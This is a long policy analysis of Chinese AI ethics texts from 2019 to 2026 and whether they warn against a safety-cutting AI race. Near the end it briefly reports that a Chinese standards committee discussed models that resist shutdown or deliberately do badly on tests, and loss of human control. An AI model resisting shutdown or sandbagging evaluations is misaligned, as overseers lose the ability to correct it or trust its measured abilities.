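Suppose a laboratory in Beijing and another in California, neither wishing the other harm, each plan three months of safety tests before releasing a new system. The Californian laboratory then moves its release two months earlier, and the Beijing laboratory cuts its tests to one month to keep up.

The Beijing AI Principles do not define a race, so a manager in Beijing who consulted them could not tell whether one had begun. The term could mean any competition to be first, only a competition that reduces safety, or only one between states. The principles also give no test, such as whether a developer shortened its safety work after a rival's announcement, which an outside investigator could check from the dates of each.

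The principles also give the manager no duty to slow down, warn the other laboratory or share the results of safety tests. They do call on people to "share AI governance experience", but that could mean describing how a city wrote its rules for self-driving cars. It need not include the discovery that a certain kind of system fails dangerously, which is what a rival in a hurry would most need to know.

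Asilomar's Principle 5 doesn't define a race either, and it has no penalty, but it refers to "safety standards", so an auditor can at least ask whether a team met a standard. OpenAI's Charter is the only one of the three with both a trigger and an action, since OpenAI promised to stop competing if a suitable rival came close to AGI. The Beijing AI Principles could have followed that model, because Zeng's comparison included the Charter.

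The race clause needed details more than the others did. A company can start improving its systems' reliability without knowing exactly how much is enough, but it can't sensibly hold back for a competitor without knowing when to do so and whether the competitor will do the same. The omissions can be fairly defended, as they can in most declarations. Fifteen short principles can't contain a testing protocol, and the drafters called for more specific guidelines later. Universities, institutes and an industry alliance also might not have endorsed anything stricter.

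### Reception

Zeng told Xinhua that the principles showed "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", and the official English translation supports this. TechNode thought publishing in English invited foreigners into a discussion that Chinese companies had mostly conducted in Chinese, and greentfrapp also took the translation as a sign of an international audience. A wish for dialogue is compatible with the government's search for discourse power, since a country has to join a debate before it can influence the rules.

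The principles surprised many foreign writers. MIT Technology Review found them "remarkably similar" to Western frameworks and was surprised by the willingness in Chinese policy circles to discuss privacy and individual freedom. Packt Hub compared them with Google's 2018 principles and asked whether China was signalling that it was ready to talk about AI ethics after the United States had blacklisted Huawei. TechNode welcomed the text, arguing that a norm for AI could not be effective without China's support.

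Others were less impressed. Packt Hub collected several reactions from Twitter. Sherry Wong pointed to Xinjiang, where the authorities were already using computer vision and automated decisions to violate human rights, and asked whether the principles were only for AGI. Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, found "some laudable and some rather bizarre elements" and drew attention to the phrase "community of common destiny". TechNode thought the drafters had probably written in good faith, but found it hard to take the principles seriously given China's mass surveillance. This criticism is strongest against the principle on informed consent, because people cannot refuse to be watched by police through street cameras.

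Another common complaint was vagueness. TechNode called the principles another list of "feel-good sentiments" and wanted technical details of how to build systems that respect them. It quoted Chris Byrd, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who thought the world already had enough AI principles. The Hannover Messe article warned that such general rules could be interpreted in quite different ways. The blogger greentfrapp suspected from the brief, informal presentation that the drafters hadn't made much effort, although this is hard to reconcile with the consultation that Gal describes.

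Gal came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the Nesta essay, praising the Beijing AI Principles for an "applied approach" with detailed goals and best practices. Gal also calls their hands-on character and long-term outlook unique among the world's AI principles.

The two judgments partly depend on the comparison. TechNode also thought the Beijing text had more substance than the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD principles had come out three days earlier and consisted of five single-sentence principles and five single-sentence recommendations. Compared with these, the Beijing text's separate rules for users, way to withdraw data and mention of superintelligence show practical thought, although they are still vague by the standard of what an engineer would need.

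Gal overstates the uniqueness of the principles' long-term outlook. Asilomar has five principles under the heading "Longer-term Issues", and OpenAI's whole Charter is about AGI. The praise for practicality is fairer, but it fits some principles much better than others. An inspector could check whether an app lets its users withdraw their data, but could not check in the same way whether cooperation had been active enough to avoid a malicious race.

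Few early reports mentioned the race clause. Xinhua summarised the principles on human rights, inclusion and jobs but left the clause out, and TechNode also omitted it. Clark, in *Import AI 149*, noticed that the drafters emphasised international cooperation at a time of rising tension between countries. But he highlighted the principles on monopolies, training and long-term planning, even though the Charter of OpenAI, where he worked, had warned of a competitive race a year earlier.

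## The industry pledge and the ministry committee's principles of mid-2019

Two more Chinese texts on AI ethics came out within a month of the Beijing AI Principles. On May 31, 2019, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the state-led industry body, released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline. On June 17, an expert committee appointed by the science ministry published eight Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI. Both texts favour international cooperation, but neither warns against an AI race. The committee's omission is a little surprising because Yi Zeng was a member.

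### The Joint Pledge

The draft pledge has 18 articles, and the alliance invited comments from its members and the public until June 30. The signatories would be companies, universities, research institutes and industry bodies. Their aim, in DigiChina's translation, is "to promote ethics and self-discipline in China's artificial intelligence industry". Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among the alliance's 29 vice-chairs, so the alliance could have asked these companies to sign directly. They were apparently connected to the Beijing AI Principles only through another alliance.

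Some of the articles are more specific than anything in the Beijing text. Signatories would make sure humans can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over. They would carry out ethical reviews, gradually build supervision of the industry, and make principles such as safety and transparency easier to measure. Under Article 1, they would follow "human-centeredness", the approach Zeng thought too narrow, and stop AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". The translation contains neither "harmony" nor "community of common destiny".

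Article 9 covers cross-border cooperation in half a sentence and is mostly about diverse research staff and algorithms that don't discriminate. The cooperation is meant to strengthen agreement on how to govern AI. The drafters didn't connect it with competition or safety testing.

Yet the alliance was better placed than most bodies to deal with corner-cutting, because rivals belonged to it and it planned to supervise them. In the earlier invented race for a prize of 100, in the version where a developer loses only the prize in a disaster, being hasty gains a developer 22 against a careful rival and 30 against a hasty one. If the alliance always caught developers who skipped tests and fined them more than 30, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If it caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed 60. The draft has no fines or other penalties, so the alliance's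 supervision would have depended on reputation and on its influence with the state.

Article 8, which encourages new kinds of insurance to spread the risks of AI across society, might even have made haste more attractive. In the version of the race where each developer also loses 200 in a disaster, two developers who trust each other both choose to be careful. If an insurer repays the 200 and charges everyone the same premium, haste again gives each developer a higher payoff, whatever the rival does. An insurer that charged much more to developers who skipped tests could have the opposite effect, but the drafters did not say how premiums should work.

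CAICT, the institute that leads the alliance, returned to the subject of insurance two years later. Its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with a research arm of the online retailer JD.com, recommends commercial AI insurance. It also recommends a cautious approach to research on AGI, which the draft pledge had not mentioned. Such caution would slow a race if every leading developer practised it, but a single country's caution might only change who was ahead.

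### Whether the alliance finalised the pledge

It is unclear whether the alliance ever adopted a final version. In June 2019 DigiChina could not tell whether all the members would sign one. Two years later MERICS counted the pledge among China's three seminal documents on AI ethics and called it an industry commitment, but cited the translated draft. Neither account names a company that signed.

The alliance later obtained signatures for a different text. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the companies that promised to set up safety teams and test their models rigorously. In July 2025 the alliance's secretary-general presented an expanded version in Shanghai. According to the technology news site IT Home (2025), it added international cooperation on safety and the prevention of risks from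 the most advanced AI. The 2019 draft may have been a first attempt at a signed industry pledge, which the alliance achieved in 2024.

Chinese companies still sign agreements on narrower subjects. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 28 other companies were the first to sign a pact on how AI agents handle personal data. A company can keep this commitment whatever its competitors do, unlike a promise about racing.

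### The committee and its eight principles

The science ministry set up its committee in early 2019. DigiChina names seven members:

- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the chairman
- Li Renhan of Shanghai University
- Tiejun Huang of Peking University
- Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law
- Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen of JD.com
- Yin Qi of Megvii

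Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. In the introduction to its Chinese text, the committee says that online suggestions, repeated expert discussion and wide consultation produced a broad consensus. It does not say who took part or what they disagreed about. The introduction also states that the office responsible for carrying out the State Council's 2017 plan created the committee. Its members were therefore writing ethical principles for a programme meant to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

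The eight principles cover harmony, fairness, the sharing of AI's benefits, privacy, safety, responsibility, cooperation and "agile governance", meaning rules that keep up with the technology. Like the Beijing drafters, the committee put the "community of common destiny" in its preamble. Under agile governance, it called for continued research into the risks of "increasingly advanced AI". The Beijing drafters had named AGI and superintelligence in the corresponding passage, so the committee's text, though more official, is vaguer about the technology that worried OpenAI.

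### How harmony moved

The Beijing AI Principles covered harmony, international cooperation and racing in a single principle, "Harmony and Cooperation". The ministry committee wrote about harmony, cooperation and competition in three separate principles and did not mention a race.

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles (May 25) | Draft Joint Pledge (May 31) | Governance Principles (June 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
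| Harmony | Paired with cooperation | Not mentioned | Between humans and machines |
| Purpose of international cooperation | To avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience and cope with AI's effects | To strengthen agreement on governance | To form an international framework for governance |
| Competition | Avoid a malicious race; prevent monopolies | Break up platform monopolies | Avoid monopolies; encourage "open and orderly competition" |
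| Common destiny | In the preamble | Not mentioned | In the preamble |
| Future AI | Research the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research "potential risks" | Research the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" |

Under the committee's first principle, AI should "promote human-machine harmony" and serve human civilization. The seventh principle, on open collaboration, encourages exchanges across disciplines, fields, regions and borders, much as the Beijing clause did. But it doesn't use the word "harmony", and it aims for a widely accepted set of international rules.

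Zeng may have been responsible for this change. Harmony between people and machines was the main subject of the principles he wrote in 2018, so the committee's wording is closer to his original idea than the Beijing clause was. The wording also suited a government committee, because ministries and companies can promote good relations between people and machines without restraining themselves towards rivals. But the change separated the Chinese ideal of harmony from relations between rivals, the one subject on which it might have supported race avoidance.

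The same committee used "harmony" even more loosely in its Ethical Norms of September 2021. The first article lists it with fairness, justice and security as general aims, without specifying who should be in harmony with whom.

### "Orderly competition" and respect for each country

English translations of the committee's principles differ somewhat in their wording on competition and other countries. DigiChina made one, and the state newspaper China Daily published another, which Zeng's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted. The table compares both with the Chinese original.

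| Chinese | DigiChina | China Daily | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 开放有序竞争 | open and orderly competition | open and fair competition | open and orderly competition |
| 有序发展 | orderly development | healthy development | orderly development |
| 社会安全 | societal security | social security | safety or security of society |
| 尊重人类权益 | respecting human rights | respecting human rights | respecting the rights and interests of humans |
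| 有利于人类 | beneficial to society | beneficial for human society | beneficial to humankind |

China Daily's version twice replaces "orderly" with "fair," a word that foreign readers would find more familiar. "Fair" means that the same rules apply to everyone, while "orderly" means that somebody, in China usually the government, keeps competition within limits. Chinese officials often call price wars and wasteful duplicate investment "disorderly" competition, so they could in principle use the same word for companies that rush untested systems to market.

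The context makes this reading unlikely, because the phrase comes right after a warning against data and platform monopolies, in the principle on inclusion and sharing. The committee seems to have wanted more competition in markets. This does not contradict race avoidance, but the Governance Principles present open and orderly competition as good without mentioning that competition can make AI less safe.

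In its principle on open collaboration, the committee called for international dialogue "with full respect for each country's principles and practices for AI governance", in DigiChina's translation. The Chinese is slightly stronger, because it makes respect a premise (前提) of the whole effort.

Suppose a government lets its laboratories release powerful systems after a week of testing so they stay ahead, and another government objects. The first could reply that a week of testing is its national practice and deserves full respect. Under the Beijing clause, the objector could at least ask whether the first government was taking part in a malicious race. A rule against racing is only useful if it allows countries to criticise each other's practices, and the committee's phrase discourages such criticism.

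Governments often want such assurances before they will talk at all, so the phrase may have been a reasonable concession to make talks possible. The phrase also protects practices unrelated to racing, including police surveillance. Chinese diplomacy on AI ethics still uses similar wording. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a plan that calls on countries to act "in light of their national conditions".

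### "Human rights" and "societal security"

Under both English versions of the committee's first principle, AI development should be based on safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights. MERICS warned European readers not to take either phrase at face value. Its analysts wrote that the mention of human rights does not imply support for liberal democratic values. They took "societal security" to mean stability on the Communist Party's terms, with priority over individual freedom.

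The Chinese wording supports their warning about human rights more strongly than the English does. The usual Chinese term for human rights is 人权 (*renquan*), which appears in China's constitution, but the committee wrote 人类权益 (*renlei quanyi*). *Quanyi* means "rights and interests" and is common in phrases about consumers and workers. Both translations render *quanyi* as "rights" here, but as "rights and interests" in the next principle, where it applies to stakeholders.

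*Renlei* means humankind. Coming just after a mention of human-machine harmony, the phrase could mean that AI should respect the interests of humans as a species. A government could accept that and still deny that any particular prisoner has rights against the state. The committee promised individuals some specific rights, including the right to know how others use their personal information and the right to choose. But it left out dignity and freedom, which both the Beijing AI Principles and the draft pledge mention.

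The wording may have been deliberate or habitual, and no published comment by a member explains it. The Chinese text of the government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative repeats the phrase about societal security and human interests word for word.

"Societal security" is harder to interpret because *anquan* covers both safety and security. An engineer could read the phrase as a demand that AI not injure the public. A Chinese official might think first of public order, since China's emergency law treats "social security incidents", such as terrorist attacks, as a category alongside natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. China Daily's translation, "social security", is the least helpful, because most English speakers will think of pensions. MERICS is probably right about how the state would apply the phrase, but the committee also opposes misuse of AI in the same sentence, and its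 scientists may have meant ordinary safety as well.

### The Shanghai guidelines of August 2019

Shanghai also produced two texts that summer. On July 2 a new expert committee there issued an AI security initiative with eight aims. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) lists "peaceful use" and "open cooperation" among them. Peaceful use sounds closer to Asilomar's principle on an arms race than to its principle on careless developers. None of the eight mentions a race, and the same announcement describes Shanghai as speeding up construction of an "AI highland", a leading centre for the industry.

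The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* (2019) followed on August 30. According to its introduction, a news site linked to a Communist Party newspaper published the guidelines as an image file, in Chinese only and without named authors. They cover algorithm security, data security, intellectual property, employment and legal liability. For each subject, the drafters describe the risks and then propose legal responses.

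These guidelines contain no language about an AI race and no clause on international cooperation. They mention other countries only as places to which an AI system might send users' data without permission. The drafters wanted algorithm security assessments and testing of important applications, which would help limit corner-cutting if the law required them. But they treated technical flaws as a problem within a product and did not ask whether competition makes such flaws more common.

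Other parts of the guidelines might strengthen competition. The drafters wanted broader and faster patent protection for algorithms, and large profits for AI companies while the state redistributed more income. A patent usually goes to whoever files first, so broader protection gives a team more to gain from winning and more reason to mind losing to a rival. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team skimps more on safety the more it minds losing.

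The drafters also called AI products "tools" that cannot be legally responsible for anything. They thought future systems with "self-awareness" might break the law, but they did not discuss what people might owe such systems. About three months after the Beijing AI Principles, an official conference in China's other big AI centre published a text that included neither of Zeng's themes, harmony and avoiding a race. The text was a narrower legal document, so the omission doesn't mean anyone in Shanghai had rejected them.

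### Why the race clause is missing

The committee began work before the Beijing AI Principles came out, and the science minister said in May that it was already drafting. Its members may never have discussed a race clause, so the lack of one in their text does not show that they read the Beijing principles and removed it. Most AI principles of the time also lacked one, including the European Union's requirements for trustworthy AI, which MERICS finds closely resemble parts of the committee's text. If the committee worked from European models, it would not have found a race clause in them. The Beijing principles were the exception, and their inclusion of the clause may need explaining more than the committee's omission.

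At least two members knew about the issue of racing. Zeng had just led the drafting of the Beijing clause. Huang had sat on a panel at the 2019 conference in Puerto Rico, where a speaker discussed racing and cooperation at length.

Brevity does not convincingly explain the omission either. The Beijing principles oppose a malicious race in a few words. The AIIA's 18 articles cover insurance and retraining, and the committee's principles include energy-saving growth and science education. The committee's longer 2021 Ethical Norms set out six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. The six basic requirements cover human well-being, fairness, privacy, control, responsibility and ethical education, and none is about a race.

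The pledge's domestic purpose, which its drafters stated, is a good explanation for why it leaves out a race between countries. They were writing for Chinese organisations about China's own industry, and had no reason to tell Washington and Beijing how to compete. But this doesn't explain why the pledge also leaves out a race between companies. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent could have raced each other inside China, and Asilomar's Principle 5 recommends an agreement among developers like them. The drafters may have thought that common standards would solve the problem, or they may not have thought about it.

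The national aim of leading the world in AI probably made a race clause less attractive to a ministry's committee. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reports that Li Renhan, at the release of the principles, credited strong government support for some of China's rapid progress. Li also wanted regulation that would "leave room for exploration and growth". But that aim can't have made race clauses unacceptable in general, because the science ministry also backed BAAI, which had published one three weeks earlier. A government can oppose "malicious" racing while trying to win an ordinary competition.

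The committee's principles call for respect for national practices, so some members clearly cared about sovereignty. It is less clear that this concern is why the principles have no clause on avoiding a race. A clause about governments would have been in tension with the promise to respect what each government does. But a clause asking laboratories not to skip safety tests would not have conflicted with that promise, and the committee didn't include one either.

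Compromise among the members is a plausible explanation but has the least evidence behind it. Zeng was one of seven members, two of the others worked for companies that faced competition, and groups seeking broad consensus tend to remove whatever any member dislikes. But members could discuss international tension. Zhang quotes Xue Lan, the chairman, saying that AI was changing national security and relations between countries. Zeng called for "a global collaborative mechanism" because many countries shared worries about deepfakes and AI's effects on society, but he did not mention a race.

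The published record therefore supports the pledge's domestic purpose as a partial explanation and is strong evidence against brevity as one. It can't show how much sovereignty, compromise or the aim of leadership influenced the committee, because each would have produced the same eight principles. Early drafts would help most, particularly if one contained a race clause that was later removed.

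## Race and cooperation in Chinese state documents after 2019

The Chinese government's three main international statements on AI do not include the Beijing clause on a "malicious AI race" or any other warning to developers against racing. The statements are the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and Xi Jinping's address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. All three oppose barriers that keep countries from developing AI.

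After 2019, Chinese officials' main complaint about AI competition became that countries were being shut out of AI development, rather than that developers were racing at the cost of safety. Official warnings about dangerous AI also grew stronger, but officials hardly ever connect the two subjects by arguing, as race avoidance does, that competition makes developers careless.

### The right to develop AI

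Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* on October 18, 2023, at a summit for China's overseas infrastructure programme. Huang notes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that this was two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and that the timing helped China set the tone. The foreign ministry's English text says all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, as well as barriers built through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions and export controls, and the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

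The Chinese wording is harsher than the official English version, which omits "maliciously" in two places. In Chinese, the ministry opposes "maliciously obstructing other countries' AI development" (恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展) and "maliciously cutting off the global AI supply chain" (恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链). The same word, *eyi* (恶意, "malicious"), probably lay behind "malicious AI race" in 2019. By 2023 it described a country withholding technology from others rather than a race that anybody might join.

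This is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that anyone reworked the Beijing clause. *Eyi* is a common word, and the ministry had used it this way before. Huang quotes a paper on AI ethics that the ministry submitted in Geneva in November 2022, in which it denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development".

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the foreign ministry also published, is milder than the Initiative. It aims to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to help the Global South (mostly poorer countries) in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It does not assign blame for the barriers, and it omits the Initiative's language about exclusive groups and coercive measures.

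The Action Plan also comes closer than the Initiative to the cooperation that Asilomar's Principle 5 recommends. It encourages AI companies from different countries to pursue "ethical and safety cooperation in specific domains and scenarios", and calls for leading countries to build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. If laboratories in Beijing and California had to accept each other's test results, each could check that the other had not skipped the tests. But the plan lists these platforms alongside joint laboratories and training programmes, in a point about helping developing countries, and does not present them as a restraint on the leading countries. Elsewhere it encourages "bold experimentation and exploration".

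Xi returned to the subject of exclusion in his Shanghai address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and warned of "new historical injustice" if poorer countries fell behind. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) put these remarks in the context of American-led restrictions that had blocked China's access to some advanced technology and spurred it to develop its own.

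Xi also wanted AI development to be "a symphony of international cooperation", with no country playing alone. The metaphor resembles the Confucian comparison of harmony to music. Xi was arguing for letting more countries take part, which does not imply that any should slow down.

Three days earlier, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had published a commentary under the byline Huan Yu Ping, apparently a pen name. Huan Yu Ping (2026) contrasted "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce resources to hoard, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as a public good. According to the commentary, oil thinking fosters "barriers, blockades and zero-sum games".

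Huan Yu Ping objects to zero-sum thinking because it shuts countries out, and does not use the usual argument for race avoidance, though it would also apply. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The usual argument is that an AI race is different, because two developers who both cut corners can each end up worse off than if both had been careful.

| Text | Exclusion | Danger | Competition |
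|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" | AI "always remains under human control" | Against "technological monopolies" |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" | "Timely risk assessment" | Avoid "redundant investment and resource waste" |
| People's Daily, July 14, 2026 | Against technological barriers that obstruct other countries | Rapid deployment without regulation "carries enormous risks" | Against "zero-sum games" |
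| Xi's address, July 17, 2026 | Against "overstretching the national security concept" | "Forestall loss of control" | Against a "solo performance by a single country" |

### Loss of control and "disorderly competition"

The passages about danger count against the hypothesis, because a government that had simply exchanged safety for access would have said less about danger over time. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes that the Shanghai address contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI. In January 2026, he had spoken of loss of control over future technologies in general.

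Xi introduced the warning by noting that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed", so he connected speed with danger. He did not discuss the causes of that speed, which obviously include rivalry between companies and between countries. An engineer could have quoted him to support more testing, but not to support an agreement with a competitor.

Arcesati also doubts that Xi meant quite the same thing by "control" as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks as one sign of a more technical worry, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

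Huan Yu Ping came close to the argument about haste by citing a United Nations scientific panel, which had found enormous risks in deploying AI rapidly, on a large scale and without regulation. In the commentary's next sentence, however, Huan Yu Ping accused "certain countries" of using AI governance to keep their competitive advantage.

The nearest official counterpart to the Beijing race clause is a remark by Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, at Davos in January 2025. In the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding warned that if countries descended into "a disorderly competition", it would become a "gray rhino", an obvious but neglected danger. He said a driver on an expressway would not feel safe pressing the accelerator without knowing that the brakes worked. He added that China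 would not "engage in excessive international competition".

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the same remark from a video recording as "reckless competition among countries". "Reckless" suggests developers who skip tests. The other translation, "disorderly", is the opposite of the "orderly competition" that the science ministry's committee had encouraged in 2019, and it could mean only that countries lack common rules. Ding proposed making rules through the United Nations, which fits this second meaning slightly better. Under either translation, he treated competition between countries as a danger in itself, which the hypothesis cannot explain.

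The strongest language of restraint is in a document about weapons, the foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The ministry wanted to prevent an arms race and asked countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", which is close to Asilomar's principle on autonomous weapons. But it also asked for "self-restraint on AI research and development activities" and warned against "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". Premature use is roughly the concern of Asilomar's Principle 5.

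The 2021 paper also opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and defends every country's right to technological progress. The Chinese state therefore made both objections in one document almost two years before the Initiative. By then the United States had blacklisted Huawei and several Chinese AI companies but had not yet imposed its broad controls on AI chips.

The government objected to exclusion and to danger at the same time, rather than replacing one objection with the other, and it called for restraint in research only on military AI. The race clause came from a research institute and was never a government position, so officials could not later have abandoned it. The clause also gave no safety reason for avoiding a race, so the hypothesis overstates how clear the starting point was.

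The objection to racing would restrain whoever endorses it, including a Chinese laboratory that is ahead, while the objection to exclusion would mostly require other countries to change what they do. A laboratory in Beijing could satisfy every clause on access by letting anyone download its new model, even if it had skipped half its safety tests to release the model first.

Ending exclusion might or might not make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two teams with a capability range of 1 and an enmity of 0.5 choose full safety, a level of 1. If export controls make the teams completely hostile, the safety level falls to 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. But export controls also hold one team back, and if this doubles the range of capability, the safety level returns to 1. A Chinese official who thinks the controls make AI more dangerous and an American official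 who thinks the opposite could each be right about one of these effects.

### Yi Zeng, Xue Lan and CnAISDA

Two scientists who worked on the 2019 principles, Xue Lan as chair of the science ministry's committee and Yi Zeng as a member, are now among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries.

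*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources to describe the 人工智能发展与安全研究网络, a coalition of existing bodies with its address at Tsinghua University. The members include BAAI, which released the Beijing AI Principles, and CAICT, which leads the alliance behind the 2019 industry pledge. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The coalition's English name puts safety before development, reversing the order in the Chinese name.

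CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test advanced models, as Britain's institute does, although some CnAISDA members run their own tests. CnAISDA imposes no binding duties on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues conclude that its leaders seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably supports it mainly to take part in global discussions.

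Zeng's position had become much more demanding since 2019. According to MIRI, he told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Unlike the Beijing race clause, the letter specified a trigger and an action.

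In April 2026 Zeng and Xue spoke on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xue called existing international agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

As an early test of the group's influence in China, Singer and colleagues proposed looking at how seriously the country's leaders discussed advanced AI at the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, and whether concrete commitments followed. The Action Plan released there devotes a full point to safety, including risk assessment, information sharing and emergency response, but it places no new obligations on Chinese developers. By this test, the group did better on serious discussion than on concrete commitments.

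Technical bodies have since gone into more detail. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published ethics and safety guidelines in May 2026, with Alibaba, Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek among the drafters. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that "leadership over AI applications" must belong to humans, who should be able to intervene at key stages. Several of the drafters are rivals and could have discussed a shared minimum standard for testing, but the article mentions no provision on competition. The guidelines are for reference only.

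In September the same committee published a broader framework, which MIRI quotes. The committee described a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and asked whether the technology might advance beyond human control. It also discussed reports of models that resist being shut down or deliberately do badly on tests.

### Willingness to coordinate, or diplomacy

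The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which could hardly work without China. Its memo, last updated in October 2026, collects Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing would be willing to coordinate. The best part of this evidence is the range of people who voiced concern, including the president, the premier, a vice premier, an ambassador to the United Nations, a standards committee and several scientists. The ambassador, Zhang Jun, said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The memo also includes one actual limit, which Xi agreed to with President Biden in November 2024, that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

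However, the passages MIRI selects make its argument look stronger than the full documents would. MIRI quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but omits his next sentence, in which he opposes overstretching national security. It quotes the Initiative's passage on preventing risks but not the one on obstruction. It dates China's willingness to engage from the State Council's 2017 plan, whose goals also included a first-mover advantage. According to Huang, Ambassador Zhang Jun also used his speech about the stop button to accuse "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to keep its technological hegemony.

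Huang sees much of the same language as serving China's interests. In his view, the Initiative wins support from developing countries and resists American chip controls while China is behind on the most advanced systems. He cautions against relying too much on signatures, because in 2021 China signed a UNESCO text against mass surveillance that would have banned China's own practices. But he thinks the Initiative's concrete proposals on testing and risk levels are close enough to British, American and European ones to make cooperation on security practical.

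Events in July 2026 support the more sceptical view. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced a powerful model, Kimi K3, at the time of the conference where Xi warned about loss of control. The government unveiled an action plan on the day of his speech. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists better data, more access to computing power and open-source development among its measures.

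Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, expects China to pursue AI competition vigorously. She describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had just established in Shanghai, as a bid to compete with the United States over governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She also expects tighter regulation and more testing before release, which she sees as compatible with faster development.

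Chinese commentators have meanwhile given "race" a different meaning. Xiao Qian, a vice-dean at Tsinghua, opens Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) by citing Kimi K3 as a sign that China is no longer merely catching up. The article then contrasts treating AI as a strategic asset behind export controls with treating it as a public good. Xiao mentions loss of control and recommends talks on safety standards, but the article's alternative to a race is wider access rather than slower development. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, raises a related concern that rivalry could "harden into domination or permanent confrontation".

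Some Chinese experts go further and treat calls for restraint as part of the exclusion. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that they thought both sides of the American argument over slowing AI wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Sputnik is Russian state media and was relaying a Chinese newspaper, so this is not an official position. It does show a serious difficulty for race avoidance, because a country that believes it is behind can take a call to stop racing as a demand to stay there, and so see the norm itself as a form of exclusion.

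Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers an explanation that allows for both sincerity and self-interest. In Lu's account, officials treated the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. As Chinese models approached the frontier, their safety became China's problem too, and China had to address other countries' fears if it wanted to lead. Lu adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, and leaves open whether action will follow.

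The record supports MIRI's view that China is willing to talk, but also the sceptics' view that it has so far been unwilling to slow down. A rule that made a Chinese company delay a powerful model while an American competitor went ahead would be much better evidence of a willingness to slow down than another speech. Even a rule could be ambiguous, because officials might have other motives. Arcesati notes reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models, and she can't tell whether officials fear unsafe AI or the loss of valuable know-how.

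### The talks with the United States in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed in a briefing reported by The Standard. Before the two leaders' next summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to expect a slowdown, but not to rule one out.

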